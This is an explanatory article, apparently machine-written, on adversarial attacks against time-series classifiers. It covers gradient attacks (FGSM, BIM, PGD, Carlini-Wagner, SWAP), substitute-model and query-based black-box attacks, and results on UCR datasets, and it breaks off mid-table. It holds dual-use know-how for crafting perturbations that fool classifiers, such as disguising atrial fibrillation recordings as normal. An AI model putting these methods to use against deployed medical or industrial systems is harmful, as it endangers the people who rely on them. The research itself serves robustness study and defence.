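# Adversarial attacks on time-series classifiers and the statistical features they exploit

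## What is an adversarial attack on a time-series classifier?

A time-series classifier is a program that assigns a label to a sequence of measurements. It may label a heartbeat as normal or irregular, or an engine as healthy or faulty based on a recording of its noise. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to such a sequence that makes the classifier assign the wrong label. Researchers first described these attacks against image classifiers in 2014 and extended them to time series a few years later.

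*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example using coffee. A spectrograph measures a coffee sample at several hundred wavelengths, and a neural network classifies the resulting curve as Robusta or the more expensive Arabica. The network classified every unaltered test curve correctly. When the researchers added a slight ripple to a Robusta curve, the network classified it as Arabica, an error that could let a dishonest seller pass off Robusta as Arabica. Across the whole test set, one simple attack of this kind reduced the network's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

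### Series, perturbation and budget

A time series is an ordered list of T numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_T). A univariate series has one number at each step, and a multivariate series has several, one for each channel. The numbers don't have to be ordered in time. The coffee curve is ordered by wavelength, and *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023), a large comparison of classifiers, also includes sound spectra and the outlines of images. A classifier f takes the series and returns a label, usually by computing a probability for each class and picking the class with the highest. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which is another list of T numbers, so that the classifier receives x + δ.

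Without a limit on the perturbation δ, an attacker could replace the series with a curve from another class, so the definition needs a perturbation budget, ε. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δₜ|, is the largest change at any single time step. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δₜ²), combines the changes over the whole series. The attacker must keep the chosen norm at or below ε.

The same ε allows very different changes under the two norms. The Coffee curves have 286 points, according to the dataset table in *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023). Moving every point by 0.1 produces a change with a maximum norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 0.1 × √286, or about 1.7. An attacker limited to a Euclidean norm of 1.7 could make that change, or could move a single point by 1.7.

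For a multivariate series, the limit on the perturbation can apply to each channel at each time step. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) uses such a limit in attacking a classifier of beam-loss signals at the physics laboratory CERN. A perturbation in one short stretch of the recording makes the classifier miss the signal it was built to detect.

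Papers also differ on what counts as a success. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues define an attack by a change in the predicted label. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the prediction differ from the true label, so a series that the classifier already got wrong can count as a success. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 series correctly and an attack flips 45 of those 90. Its robust accuracy, the accuracy on attacked series, is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if only the 90 correctly classified series are counted, and 55% if all 100 are counted, because the 10 that were already misclassified are included as successes.

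### Simple statistics and z-normalisation

Summary statistics are numbers computed from a whole series or a stretch of it. Five recur in research on these attacks, and the table gives their values for the series 1, 3, 4, 5, 7.

| Statistic | Formula | Value for 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, μ | Σ xₜ / T | 20 / 5 = 4 |
| Variance, σ² | Σ (xₜ − μ)² / T | (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9) / 5 = 4 |
| Skewness | Σ (xₜ − μ)³ / (T σ³) | 0 |
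| Kurtosis | Σ (xₜ − μ)⁴ / (T σ⁴) | 164 / 80 = 2.05 |
| Root mean square | √(Σ xₜ² / T) | √20 ≈ 4.47 |

The standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance, here 2. Skewness measures how lopsided the values are around their mean, and kurtosis measures how much weight the extreme values carry. None of the five statistics depends on the order of the numbers. The series 7, 1, 4, 3, 5 has the same values in every row, although its curve zigzags and the original climbs steadily. A windowed standard deviation, computed within short stretches of the series, does depend on order.

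Z-normalisation subtracts the mean from every point and divides by the standard deviation. The example becomes −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.5. Every normalised series has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and root mean square 1, but keeps its original skewness and kurtosis. So of the five statistics, only skewness and kurtosis can differ between normalised series.

Normalisation also gives the budget a fixed meaning. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues set ε to 0.1, which on normalised data is a tenth of a standard deviation, whatever the original unit. In the example, this corresponds to 0.2 on the original scale. The budget also limits how much an attack can change the simplest statistics. If no point moves by more than 0.1, the mean cannot move by more than 0.1, and the standard deviation must stay between 0.9 and 1.1. On raw data, the same ε could be enormous or negligible. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*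 (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) uses a budget of 10 on heart recordings, which is meaningful only in the recordings' own units.

Most of the experiments use the UCR archive, a public collection of classification datasets that researchers at the University of California, Riverside, started in 2002. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes its growth from 16 datasets to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018. Each dataset has a fixed split into training and test series, and some are tiny. Coffee has 28 training series and 28 test series, so misclassifying one more test series lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

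Dau and colleagues use GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements taken from video of actors, to argue for normalisation. The absolute height of a hand would help a classifier slightly, but that advantage would disappear if someone zoomed the camera or an actor changed shoes. They still left the newer datasets raw where they could, so some datasets are normalised and others are not. *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026) used 85 of the datasets, of which 70 were already normalised and 9 had to be normalised by hand.

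Henderson and Fulcher (2026), in *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, point to ECG200, a heartbeat dataset that its creators normalised incorrectly. Correct normalisation would give every series the same sum of squares. In ECG200 that sum differs between the two classes and is enough on its own to separate them perfectly.

A classifier trained on ECG200 could therefore rely on one crude statistic, and an attack that shifted that statistic would mislead it. But almost any perturbation changes some statistic. Roughening a smooth stretch, for instance, raises its windowed standard deviation. A detector could pick up this change even if the classifier never relied on that statistic. People use "exploit" for both situations, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

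### The classifiers under attack

Convolutional networks slide short filters along the series, multiplying each filter's weights by the values beneath them and adding the products at each position. The filter (−1, 0, 1) turns 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 into 3, 2, 3 and the shuffled 7, 1, 4, 3, 5 into −3, 2, 1. So a network can distinguish these two series, even though the five statistics cannot. Adding a constant to every point doesn't change this filter's output, because its weights sum to zero, but a network can also learn filters that respond to the level.

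ResNet, the network that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked, has nine convolutional layers with filters 8, 5 and 3 points long. It averages the output of each of its last 128 filters over time and computes the class probabilities from those averages, which summarize learned patterns rather than the raw measurements. InceptionTime combines the predictions of five convolutional networks, each of which applies filters of several lengths in parallel.

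A recurrent network reads the series one step at a time and updates an internal state from the previous state and the new value. The state after the last step determines the label. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, designed an attack for recurrent networks. They argue that the usual methods are poorly suited to these networks because an attacker has to unfold all T updates to work out how an early point affects the label, which takes a lot of computation on long series.

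Nearest-neighbour classification gives a new series the label of the closest series in the training set, without learning any weights. Euclidean distance compares each point with the point at the same position in the other series. Dynamic time warping lets a point match a slightly earlier or later one, so a heartbeat that arrives a moment late still lines up. For years, nearest-neighbour classification with dynamic time warping was the standard that new methods tried to beat.

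Other classifiers reduce the series to a list of numbers and pass it to a standard learning method. ROCKET applies thousands of random filters, records each filter's maximum output and the share of its outputs above zero, and passes these numbers to a linear classifier. Catch22 computes 22 features chosen for their usefulness across the UCR archive. On 112 of the archive's datasets, Middlehurst and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 79.5% for catch22 with a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), compared with 75.6% for nearest neighbour with dynamic time warping.

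*The Canonical Interval Forest (CIF) Classifier for Time Series Classification* (Middlehurst, Large and Bagnall, 2020) reports that the designers of catch22 started with more than 7,600 candidate features and removed 766 that were sensitive to mean and variance, because most of the archive is normalised. An attacker who changes only the overall mean or scale of a series therefore doesn't affect its catch22 features. An extended version, catch24, adds the two statistics back. The time series forest, an older method, instead uses the mean, standard deviation and slope of randomly chosen intervals. These can still differ between intervals after the whole series is normalised, because the values in one interval can be higher or lower than those in the rest of the series.

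### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute the gradient of the loss, which measures the classifier's error. The attacker uses the gradient to see how a tiny change at each time step would affect the loss, and so which way to push each point. A black-box attacker has no such access, but can send series to the classifier and observe its answers, or train a substitute model, attack that, and rely on the perturbation also working on the real target. *GENADA* (2026), an attack framework, still classifies attacks by the attacker's access, the distance measure, and the method for finding the perturbation.

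An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Han and colleagues used a targeted attack on recordings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, altering them until the network classified them as normal. For the other classes in their data, they accepted any change of label.

Most attacks compute a separate perturbation for each series. A universal attack uses one perturbation that works on many series, so the attacker can prepare it before the target series is recorded. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) presents both kinds of attack.

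The effect of an attack also depends on where the attacker changes the data. In experiments on archive data that are already normalised, the attacker edits the normalised values directly. Someone who tampers with a sensor changes the data before this step, and if the system then normalises each incoming series, it removes any constant offset added at the sensor.

### When is a change small enough?

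Researchers who attack image classifiers usually require that a person not notice the change, which is easy to achieve with photographs. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes perturbations smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, too fine for a standard image file to store. It also notes that imperceptibility is not part of the definition of an adversarial example. The attacker needs the true class to stay the same, and anyone can check this by looking at the photograph.

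Noticing that a curve has changed is different from judging its class, and changes are often easier to see in curves than in images. Wang and colleagues altered one pixel of a photograph and one point of an ECG200 heartbeat by the same proportion, about 38%. The altered pixel is hard to find, but the altered point creates an obvious spike in the heartbeat. Gu and colleagues compare changing one point of a series to changing a whole line of pixels. They add that the simplest gradient attack, which moves each point up or down by exactly ε, leaves square steps that people notice at once.

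Judging the class of an altered curve is harder. Wang and colleagues showed 65 volunteers seven altered heartbeats next to the two classes of ECG200 and asked which class each one fitted better. The original class got 258 votes and the wrong class 164, with 33 undecided, even though the attack was designed to keep each heartbeat close to its original class. Specialists did better in a study by Han and colleagues, where two clinicians compared 250 heart recordings altered by smoothed perturbations with their originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. When the clinicians had to say which recording in a pair was the altered one, they were right 62% of the time for the smoothed perturbations and 95% of the time for a standard attack. An expert can therefore notice the alteration and still read the same diagnosis from the curve. Few people could identify the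 class of a coffee spectrum or a burst of engine noise at all.

Belkhouja and Doppa conclude that norms are the wrong way to measure how much a series has changed. In their experiments, altered series could be farther from their originals than series of two different classes were from each other. They propose bounding statistics instead. For each chosen statistic Sᵢ, such as the mean or kurtosis, the altered series must satisfy |Sᵢ(x + δ) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ. These bounds allow some drastic changes that a norm bound would forbid. Shuffling 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 into 7, 1, 4, 3, 5 destroys the upward trend but leaves all five statistics in the table unchanged, so it is allowed even when every εᵢ is zero. A maximum-norm limit of 0.1 would rule out this shuffle, but a change within that limit may still move a series from one class into a similar one.

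## How do gradient attacks work, and how much accuracy do they remove?

White-box attacks start from the gradient of the loss. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the label y. The loss is close to zero when p_y is near 1 and grows as p_y shrinks. After training has adjusted the network's weights to lower this loss, the attacker keeps them fixed and changes the input series to raise it.

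### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for images. It follows from a straight-line approximation of the loss. Let gₜ be the rate at which L changes as xₜ changes. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gₜ δₜ.

The attacker can't change L(x), so the task is to make the sum as large as possible without letting any |δₜ| exceed ε. Each term involves only one time step, which makes this easy. Where gₜ is positive, the best choice is δₜ = +ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. In one line,

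δ = ε · sign(g),

and the approximate loss rises by ε Σ |gₜ|. With a budget of 0.1 and gradients of 0.2, −3 and 0.01 at three time steps, the perturbation is +0.1, −0.1, +0.1. The third point hardly affects the loss but moves as far as the second, because under a maximum-norm budget moving it costs nothing. Under a Euclidean budget the same reasoning gives δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂, which spends most of the budget on the sensitive points.

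The attacker computes the gradient g by backpropagation, the same calculation used to train neural networks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one pass, so it takes little longer than classifying the series.

The method is exact for a linear classifier. Such a classifier computes a score s = Σ wₜxₜ + b and chooses the positive class when s is above zero. For a positive series, lowering the score always raises the loss, so δ = −ε · sign(w) is the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

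### Why many small changes add up

For example, a linear classifier might weight each of 100 time steps by either +0.05 or −0.05 and give a series a score of 0.3. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM changes each term of the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Each change lowers the score, so all 100 together reduce it by 0.5, to −0.2, and the label flips.

Random noise of the same size moves each point up or down by 0.1 with equal probability. Each term still changes by 0.005, but the signs are random, so the changes mostly cancel. Their total has a mean of zero and, because the variances of independent changes add, a variance of 100 × 0.005² = 0.0025, which gives a standard deviation of 0.05. Noise therefore typically moves the score about a tenth as much as the attack does. To flip this label, it would have to lower the score by more than 0.3, or six standard deviations, which happens less than once in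 a billion tries.

If all T time steps have weights of size m, the attack moves the score by Tmε and noise moves it by about √T · mε. The ratio is √T, which is about 5 for a series of 24 points and 22 for a series of 500. The ratio is smaller when the weights differ in size, and it falls to 1 when a single weight determines the whole score.

The example also shows why a successful attack need not change the simplest statistics. If all 100 weights are positive, the perturbation lowers every point by 0.1, so the mean shifts by the full budget. If half are positive and half negative, the mean doesn't change, but the score still falls by the same 0.5.

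Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers choose nearly linear components to make them easy to train. Their main evidence was the success of FGSM on image networks. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces, each exactly linear, that meet at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more creases than a path in a random direction. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the target class's score along the line from an original image to its altered version and found that it changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, because a path can cross many small creases and still be fairly straight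 overall. They also imply that a single gradient, measured at the original series, is an imperfect guide to the best perturbation.

### Repeating the step: BIM and PGD

A large step can overshoot the point where the loss is highest. Suppose that moving one point by δ changes the loss by δ(0.08 − δ). The slope is positive at the original value, so FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moves the point by +0.1. The loss then changes by 0.1 × (−0.02) = −0.002, which means the attack has made the classifier slightly more confident. An attacker who took steps of 0.02 and remeasured the slope after each step would stop at 0.04, where the loss is highest.

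Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this idea into the basic iterative method (BIM). The attacker starts with x⁰ = x and repeats

xᵏ⁺¹ = clip( xᵏ + α · sign(∇L(xᵏ)) ),

where α is a step much smaller than ε and ∇L(xᵏ) is the gradient at the current, partly altered series. The clip operation returns any point that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. In experiments on time series, a typical choice is 1,000 steps of 0.0005 with a budget of 0.1. A point needs 200 steps to reach the limit, which leaves 800 for changes of direction.

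Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM and BIM on 50,000 photographs. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, but larger budgets reduced it almost no further until they began to destroy the content of the image. BIM was more effective at small and medium budgets because its perturbations were finer.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random starting point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as a search for the δ within the budget that maximises the loss. The attacker picks a random series within the budget, takes gradient steps, and after each step projects the result back to the nearest allowed series. With a maximum-norm budget, this projection is the same clipping that BIM uses. With a Euclidean budget, the attacker multiplies an oversized δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. Repeating the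 procedure from new starting points reduces the risk of getting stuck at a poor local maximum.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher losses, which is why PGD became a standard test of robustness. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs, and it doesn't rule out rare perturbations that are far more damaging.

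Taking several gradient steps instead of one usually makes an attack on a time-series classifier more effective. *GENADA* compares FGSM with a ten-step version of BIM on three datasets and three kinds of network, using perturbation budgets of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. BIM changed more predictions in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and network. The difference was largest for a convolutional network on GunPoint, where FGSM changed 6.4% of the predictions and BIM changed 98.9%. The exception was a recurrent network on PowerCons, a dataset of electricity use, where FGSM changed 36.1% and BIM only 11.3%. Testing that network with BIM alone would have overestimated its robustness, even though BIM is nominally the stronger attack.

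### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM, BIM and PGD fix a budget and raise the loss as far as they can within it. The attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In its Euclidean form, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ).

The first term penalises large perturbations, and f measures how far the classifier is from making the desired mistake. To define f they use the logits Z, the raw class scores that the network later converts into probabilities. For a target class t,

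f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

With κ = 0, f is positive as long as some other class outscores the target, and zero once the target scores highest. With a larger κ, the attacker continues until the target leads by that margin. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, gives the untargeted version, which replaces the inner difference with the true class's score minus that of the highest-scoring other class. If the true class scores 3 and the others 2.5 and −1, then f = 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is the gap the attacker has to close.

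The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a value for the constant c.
2. Minimise the combined objective with many gradient steps, using Adam, an algorithm that adapts the size of its steps.
3. If the label hasn't changed, increase c. If it has, record the perturbation and try a smaller c.
4. Keep the smallest successful perturbation.

When c is too small, the size penalty dominates and the label never changes. When c is too large, the attack prioritizes any misclassification over a small change and ends with an unnecessarily large perturbation. To compare versions of the objective, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of the search for c with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps for one input, whereas FGSM needs one step.

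They compared seven choices of f, and the best produced perturbations about three times smaller than the worst, cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near the original input, where the network is confident, and roughly half a million times larger near the point where the label changes, so no single value of c suits both places. Differences between logits change much more evenly between those points.

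Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner enforce this by writing the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so any w gives a valid image. A z-normalised series has no such limits, so the attacker can search over the perturbation δ directly.

In their tests on images, the attack always reached a randomly chosen target class. FGSM reached the target for only 42% of handwritten digits, even when ε could be chosen freely. An iterated version of FGSM also succeeded every time, with similar maximum-norm distances, so most of FGSM's weakness came from taking a single step.

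### SWAP: promoting the runner-up

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWAP*, designed an attack specifically for time-series classifiers. They noticed that an earlier method, GM ("gradient method"), picks a wrong class at random and pushes its probability toward 1. If the network gives that class a very low probability, the attacker needs a large perturbation and may still fail. But an untargeted attack only needs to make the second-ranked class overtake the first.

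SWAP therefore aims only to put the runner-up class slightly ahead of the original winner. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, the attacker sets a target of γ(p₁ + p₂) for the original winner and (1 − γ)(p₁ + p₂) for the runner-up, with γ = 0.48, and leaves the other classes unchanged. For example, if the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the targets are 0.432, 0.468 and 0.10. GM might instead use targets of 0, 0 and 1.

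The attacker minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ), which is zero when the network's probabilities p match the target q. Each of 1,000 steps follows the gradient of this divergence and then clips the perturbation to the budget. When γ is exactly 0.5, the target is a tie and the attack rarely succeeds. When Dong and colleagues lowered γ slightly in a test, the success rate rose to about 90%, and lowering it further helped little.

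SWAP changed InceptionTime's predicted label for 53.4% of series in the 2018 UCR archive with a budget of 0.1, compared with 45.2% for FGSM, 44.5% for GM and 43.5% for BIM. Its successful perturbations were also smaller, averaging 0.77 in Euclidean size, compared with 1.98 for FGSM and 1.13 for BIM. Penalizing size reduced SWAP's average to 0.54 and lowered its success rate by only about one percentage point.

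Targeting the second-ranked class can't explain all of this advantage. In a two-class dataset, the only wrong class is also the second-ranked one, so SWAP and GM differ only in how far they try to raise its score. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner loss also compares the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class, but that class can change during the search, whereas SWAP fixes its choice at the start. Dong and colleagues didn't compare SWAP with the Carlini-Wagner attack or PGD.

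### The first systematic test on time series

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues knew of only one attack on a time-series classifier published before 2019, against a nearest-neighbour method on one simulated dataset. They trained ResNet on all 85 datasets in the 2015 UCR archive and attacked the test series with FGSM and BIM, changing each value by at most 0.1. They then gave the same altered series to a fully convolutional network (FCN) trained on the same data. The table shows how far accuracy fell.

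| Network and data | Fall under FGSM | Fall under BIM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, average of 85 datasets | 43.2 | 56.9 |
| FCN, on the series made to attack ResNet | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| ResNet, Beef (spectra of pure and adulterated meat) | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| ResNet, FordA (engine noise) | 57.9 | 70.2 |
| ResNet, SmallKitchenAppliances (electricity use) | 38.4 | 57.0 |

The paper gives these falls as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points, since Beef's two falls correspond exactly to 17 and 20 of its 30 test series. FGSM reduced accuracy on Coffee to 50%, the same as random guessing. On Ham, a dataset of spectra from Spanish and French hams, BIM reduced accuracy from 80% to 21%.

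Both attacks raised the loss for the network's predicted label, without using the true label. This is realistic, since an attacker may not know the true class. It also means that an attack can accidentally correct a series that the network had misclassified, so the fall in accuracy may understate how many predicted labels changed.

BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM did, and the difference was far too consistent across datasets to be chance. On FordA the difference also grew with ε. At larger values, BIM brought accuracy almost to zero, while FGSM became less effective, as in the overshooting example. When series perturbed to attack ResNet were given to FCN, FGSM kept 88% of its average fall in accuracy and BIM kept 75%, though BIM still did more damage. BIM may have lost more of its effect because repeated steps fit the perturbation more closely to the details of the network under attack.

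### How undefended networks perform now

*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) provides more recent figures. The paper is about defence, but its experiments include undefended networks as a baseline. All the attacks had a limit of ±0.1, and the iterative ones ran for 1,000 steps.

| Attack | InceptionTime accuracy (%) | ResNet18 accuracy (%) |
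|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 80.7 |
| FGSM | 48.6 | 50.0 |
| BIM | 45.3 | 49.2 |
| PGD | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 44.6 | 48.9 |
| SWAP | 46.3 | 59.2 |

ResNet18 is an 18-layer network related to ResNet. Han tested it on only two datasets from each category in the archive, so the columns don't show which network is more robust. Within each column, the attacks differ surprisingly little. PGD removed 38.6 percentage points from InceptionTime's accuracy, and FGSM removed 33.7 with a single step.

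BIM and PGD are nearly the same attack in this set-up. They use the same step size, and PGD's random starting perturbation is no larger than 0.001, a hundredth of the budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack is also less distinctive under a fixed limit, because the table records only whether it succeeds within ±0.1, not how small a perturbation it finds.

SWAP was the strongest attack in Dong and colleagues' study but not in Han's. In Han's tests, three other attacks left InceptionTime with lower accuracy, and SWAP was the weakest attack on ResNet18 by more than nine points. Dong and colleagues measured success by counting changed labels, while Han measured accuracy. Their results also differ on whether BIM beats FGSM on InceptionTime, although both studies ran BIM with 1,000 steps of 0.0005. Differences of two or three points are therefore a weak basis for ranking attacks.

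These drops in accuracy are smaller than the 43 and 57 points that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues measured with the same nominal budget, but the networks and datasets differ. Many of the datasets added in 2018 are not normalised, so a budget of 0.1 may be negligible on some of them. Averaging over all the datasets can therefore make networks look more robust than they are on the normalised ones.

Accuracy can fall below about 45%. In the *GENADA* experiments, with budgets three to four times as large, the iterative attack changed at least 82% of predictions in seven of the nine dataset-network pairs, and 67% in an eighth.

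### Which datasets are hard to attack?

In the 2019 experiments, both attacks reduced ResNet's accuracy on every dataset except DiatomSizeReduction, which contains outlines of microscopic algae. The attacks had little accuracy to remove there, because the network had overfitted a training set of 16 series and was right only 30% of the time before any attack. Ismail Fawaz (2020), in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, raised ResNet's accuracy on this dataset to 96% by adding synthetic training series.

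Short series were more genuinely resistant. ItalyPowerDemand, which has only 24 points per series, was the second-hardest dataset for both attacks. For one example series, FGSM needed a budget of at least 0.3 to change the label. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues explain that fewer points leave the attacker less total perturbation to work with. The linear example shows the same effect. With 24 weights of size 0.05, a budget of 0.1 moves the score by only 0.12, and overcoming a score of 0.3 takes a budget of 0.25. This assumes that the weights stay the same size, but a network that learns from short series may give each point more weight, which would offset some of the protection.

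Three simulated datasets, CBF, TwoPatterns and synthetic_control, were also among the six hardest to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that people designed these classes to look different, so a change too small for a person to see may also be too small to alter the network's decision. However, the archive has about three other simulated datasets, and none of them were among the six. The three resistant datasets also have fairly short series, with 60 points each in synthetic_control and 128 in the other two, compared with 500 in FordA, so length could also contribute to their resistance. Generating the same simulated classes at several lengths and attacking them would separate the two explanations.

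## Can an attacker succeed without access to the model's gradients?

An attacker without the model's gradients can attack a substitute model, query the real one, train a network to produce perturbations directly, or start from series that the classifier already gets wrong. Researchers have fooled classifiers in all these ways, but some of the methods need more access than the term "black-box" suggests.

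### Attacking a copy

Nearest-neighbour classification with dynamic time warping has no useful gradient. A tiny change to a series usually leaves the same training series closest, so the label doesn't move at all. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, attacked it in four steps:

1. Collect unlabelled series of the right kind and record the label the target classifier gives each one.
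2. Train a small convolutional network, the student, to reproduce those labels.
3. Train a second network, the adversarial transformation network, to turn a series into an altered version that the student misclassifies. Its input is the series and the student's gradient.
4. Give the altered series to the original classifier.

The transformation network learns by minimising

β‖x̂ − x‖² + ‖s(x̂) − r‖²,

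where x̂ is the altered series, s(x̂) is the student's list of class probabilities, and r is the list the attacker wants. To build r, the attacker raises the target class to 1.5 times the largest probability and rescales the list to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, with the second class as target, become 0.38, 0.57 and 0.05. The order of the other classes stays the same, which keeps the required change small.

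Karim and colleagues tested the attack on 42 UCR datasets. Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020) applied it to 18 multivariate datasets in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*. The table gives the total number of correctly classified series whose label each attack changed.

| Target classifier | Attacker sees only labels | Attacker has more access |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, 42 univariate datasets | about 6,500 | 6,449 |
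| FCN, 42 univariate datasets | 4,274 | 12,550 |
| Nearest neighbour, 18 multivariate datasets | 1,015 | 858 |
| FCN, 18 multivariate datasets | 245 | 3,018 |

Access to FCN's real gradients made a large difference to the attack. Nearest neighbour has no gradient, so the attacker with more access used class scores instead, computed from the distances to the closest training series of each class. These scores didn't help. With labels alone, the attack fooled nearest neighbour more often than FCN, so the lack of a gradient didn't protect nearest neighbour.

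The totals are hard to turn into success rates. The attacker used 50 of the 100 test series in ECG200. The label-only attack succeeded on 8 of those against nearest neighbour and 4 against FCN, while the attack with gradients succeeded on 25. The 18 multivariate test sets hold about 10,700 series. Harford and colleagues say they used half of each set here too, but some of their counts exceed half, so the 1,015 successes could be anywhere from 9% to 19% of the series attacked.

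These attacks also had no fixed budget, only a weight β that discouraged large changes. On most of the univariate datasets, the label-only attack on nearest neighbour produced a mean squared change above 0.1. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 produces a mean squared change of 0.01, so the label-only attack's typical change at each point was at least three times as large as FGSM's. However, each attack pushed every series toward one fixed class, which can make it look weaker than it is. On the Trace dataset, the label-only attack on nearest neighbour never succeeded when aimed at the first class but succeeded nine times when aimed at the second.

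### When does an attack transfer?

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' attacks transferred well from ResNet to FCN, but both are convolutional networks trained on the same labelled data. Wang and colleagues tested LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, on series made to fool ResNet, and report an average success rate of 19.5% on ten UCR datasets. That average may be too high, because on two of the datasets, ECG200 and CBF, the success rate is within one percentage point of the LSTM's error rate before any attack. Many of the "successes" there may be series the LSTM already misclassified.

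In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (2023), Ding, Zhang and colleagues trained a substitute model for each of five networks. Perturbations made on the substitutes worked 33% of the time against a plain convolutional network but only 2% against a recurrent one. The researchers attribute the failures to the variety of time-series classifiers, which makes it hard for one substitute to imitate them all.

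An attacker doesn't always need a close copy of the model, though. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested attacks on language models that classify internet traffic. Perturbations made using logistic regression, a simple linear model, succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 50.1% for those made using XGBoost, a much more flexible model. Transfer may depend as much on the data as on how similar the two models are.

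### Querying the classifier

An attacker who can see class probabilities can estimate the gradient by querying the model. Raising one input value by a small η and dividing the change in the target class's probability by η approximates the slope for that value. Ding and colleagues ran most of their tests on UWave, a dataset with eight classes, three channels and 315 time steps. Estimating every slope for one UWave series takes 945 queries, and the attacker has to repeat this after each step of the attack.

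Methods developed for images, such as SPSA and AutoZOOM, estimate the gradient with fewer queries by shifting all the values at once in random directions and averaging the results. Ding and colleagues argue that these estimates are inaccurate for recurrent and attention-based networks, which multiply values together and so have less regular gradients. In their example, the function x₁x₂ has the gradient (1, 3) at the point (3, 1), but raising x₁ while lowering x₂ gives the estimate (−2, 2), which has the wrong sign for x₁.

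The linear function x₁ + 3x₂ has the same gradient and gives the same wrong estimate, so the example doesn't show that multiplication is to blame. For both functions, averaging that estimate with one from a shift that raises both values recovers (1, 3) exactly. Ding and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the optimisation error that grows with the steepness of the function and the number of values, but a high limit doesn't mean the actual error is high. When they measured the actual error on UWave, joint estimation multiplied it by about 2.3 for both the recurrent and the convolutional network, and by 4.5 for the attention-based one, compared with measuring each slope separately. These results give their explanation some support for attention but little for recurrence.

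The BlackTreeS attack measures slopes one at a time, but only at the time steps it finds most influential. It splits the series into four regions, shifts each region as a block, and records how much the target probability changes. It then splits the most influential regions again, keeping at most 20 at each level, until it reaches single time steps. It changes the values there and, if the predicted label stays the same, searches again, up to a limit of 100 changed positions.

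The table gives success rates on UWave with a nominal budget of 0.3. All the attacks were targeted.

| Attack | BiRNN (recurrent) | LSTM (recurrent) | CNN | TCN (convolutional) | DynamicConv (attention) | Average |
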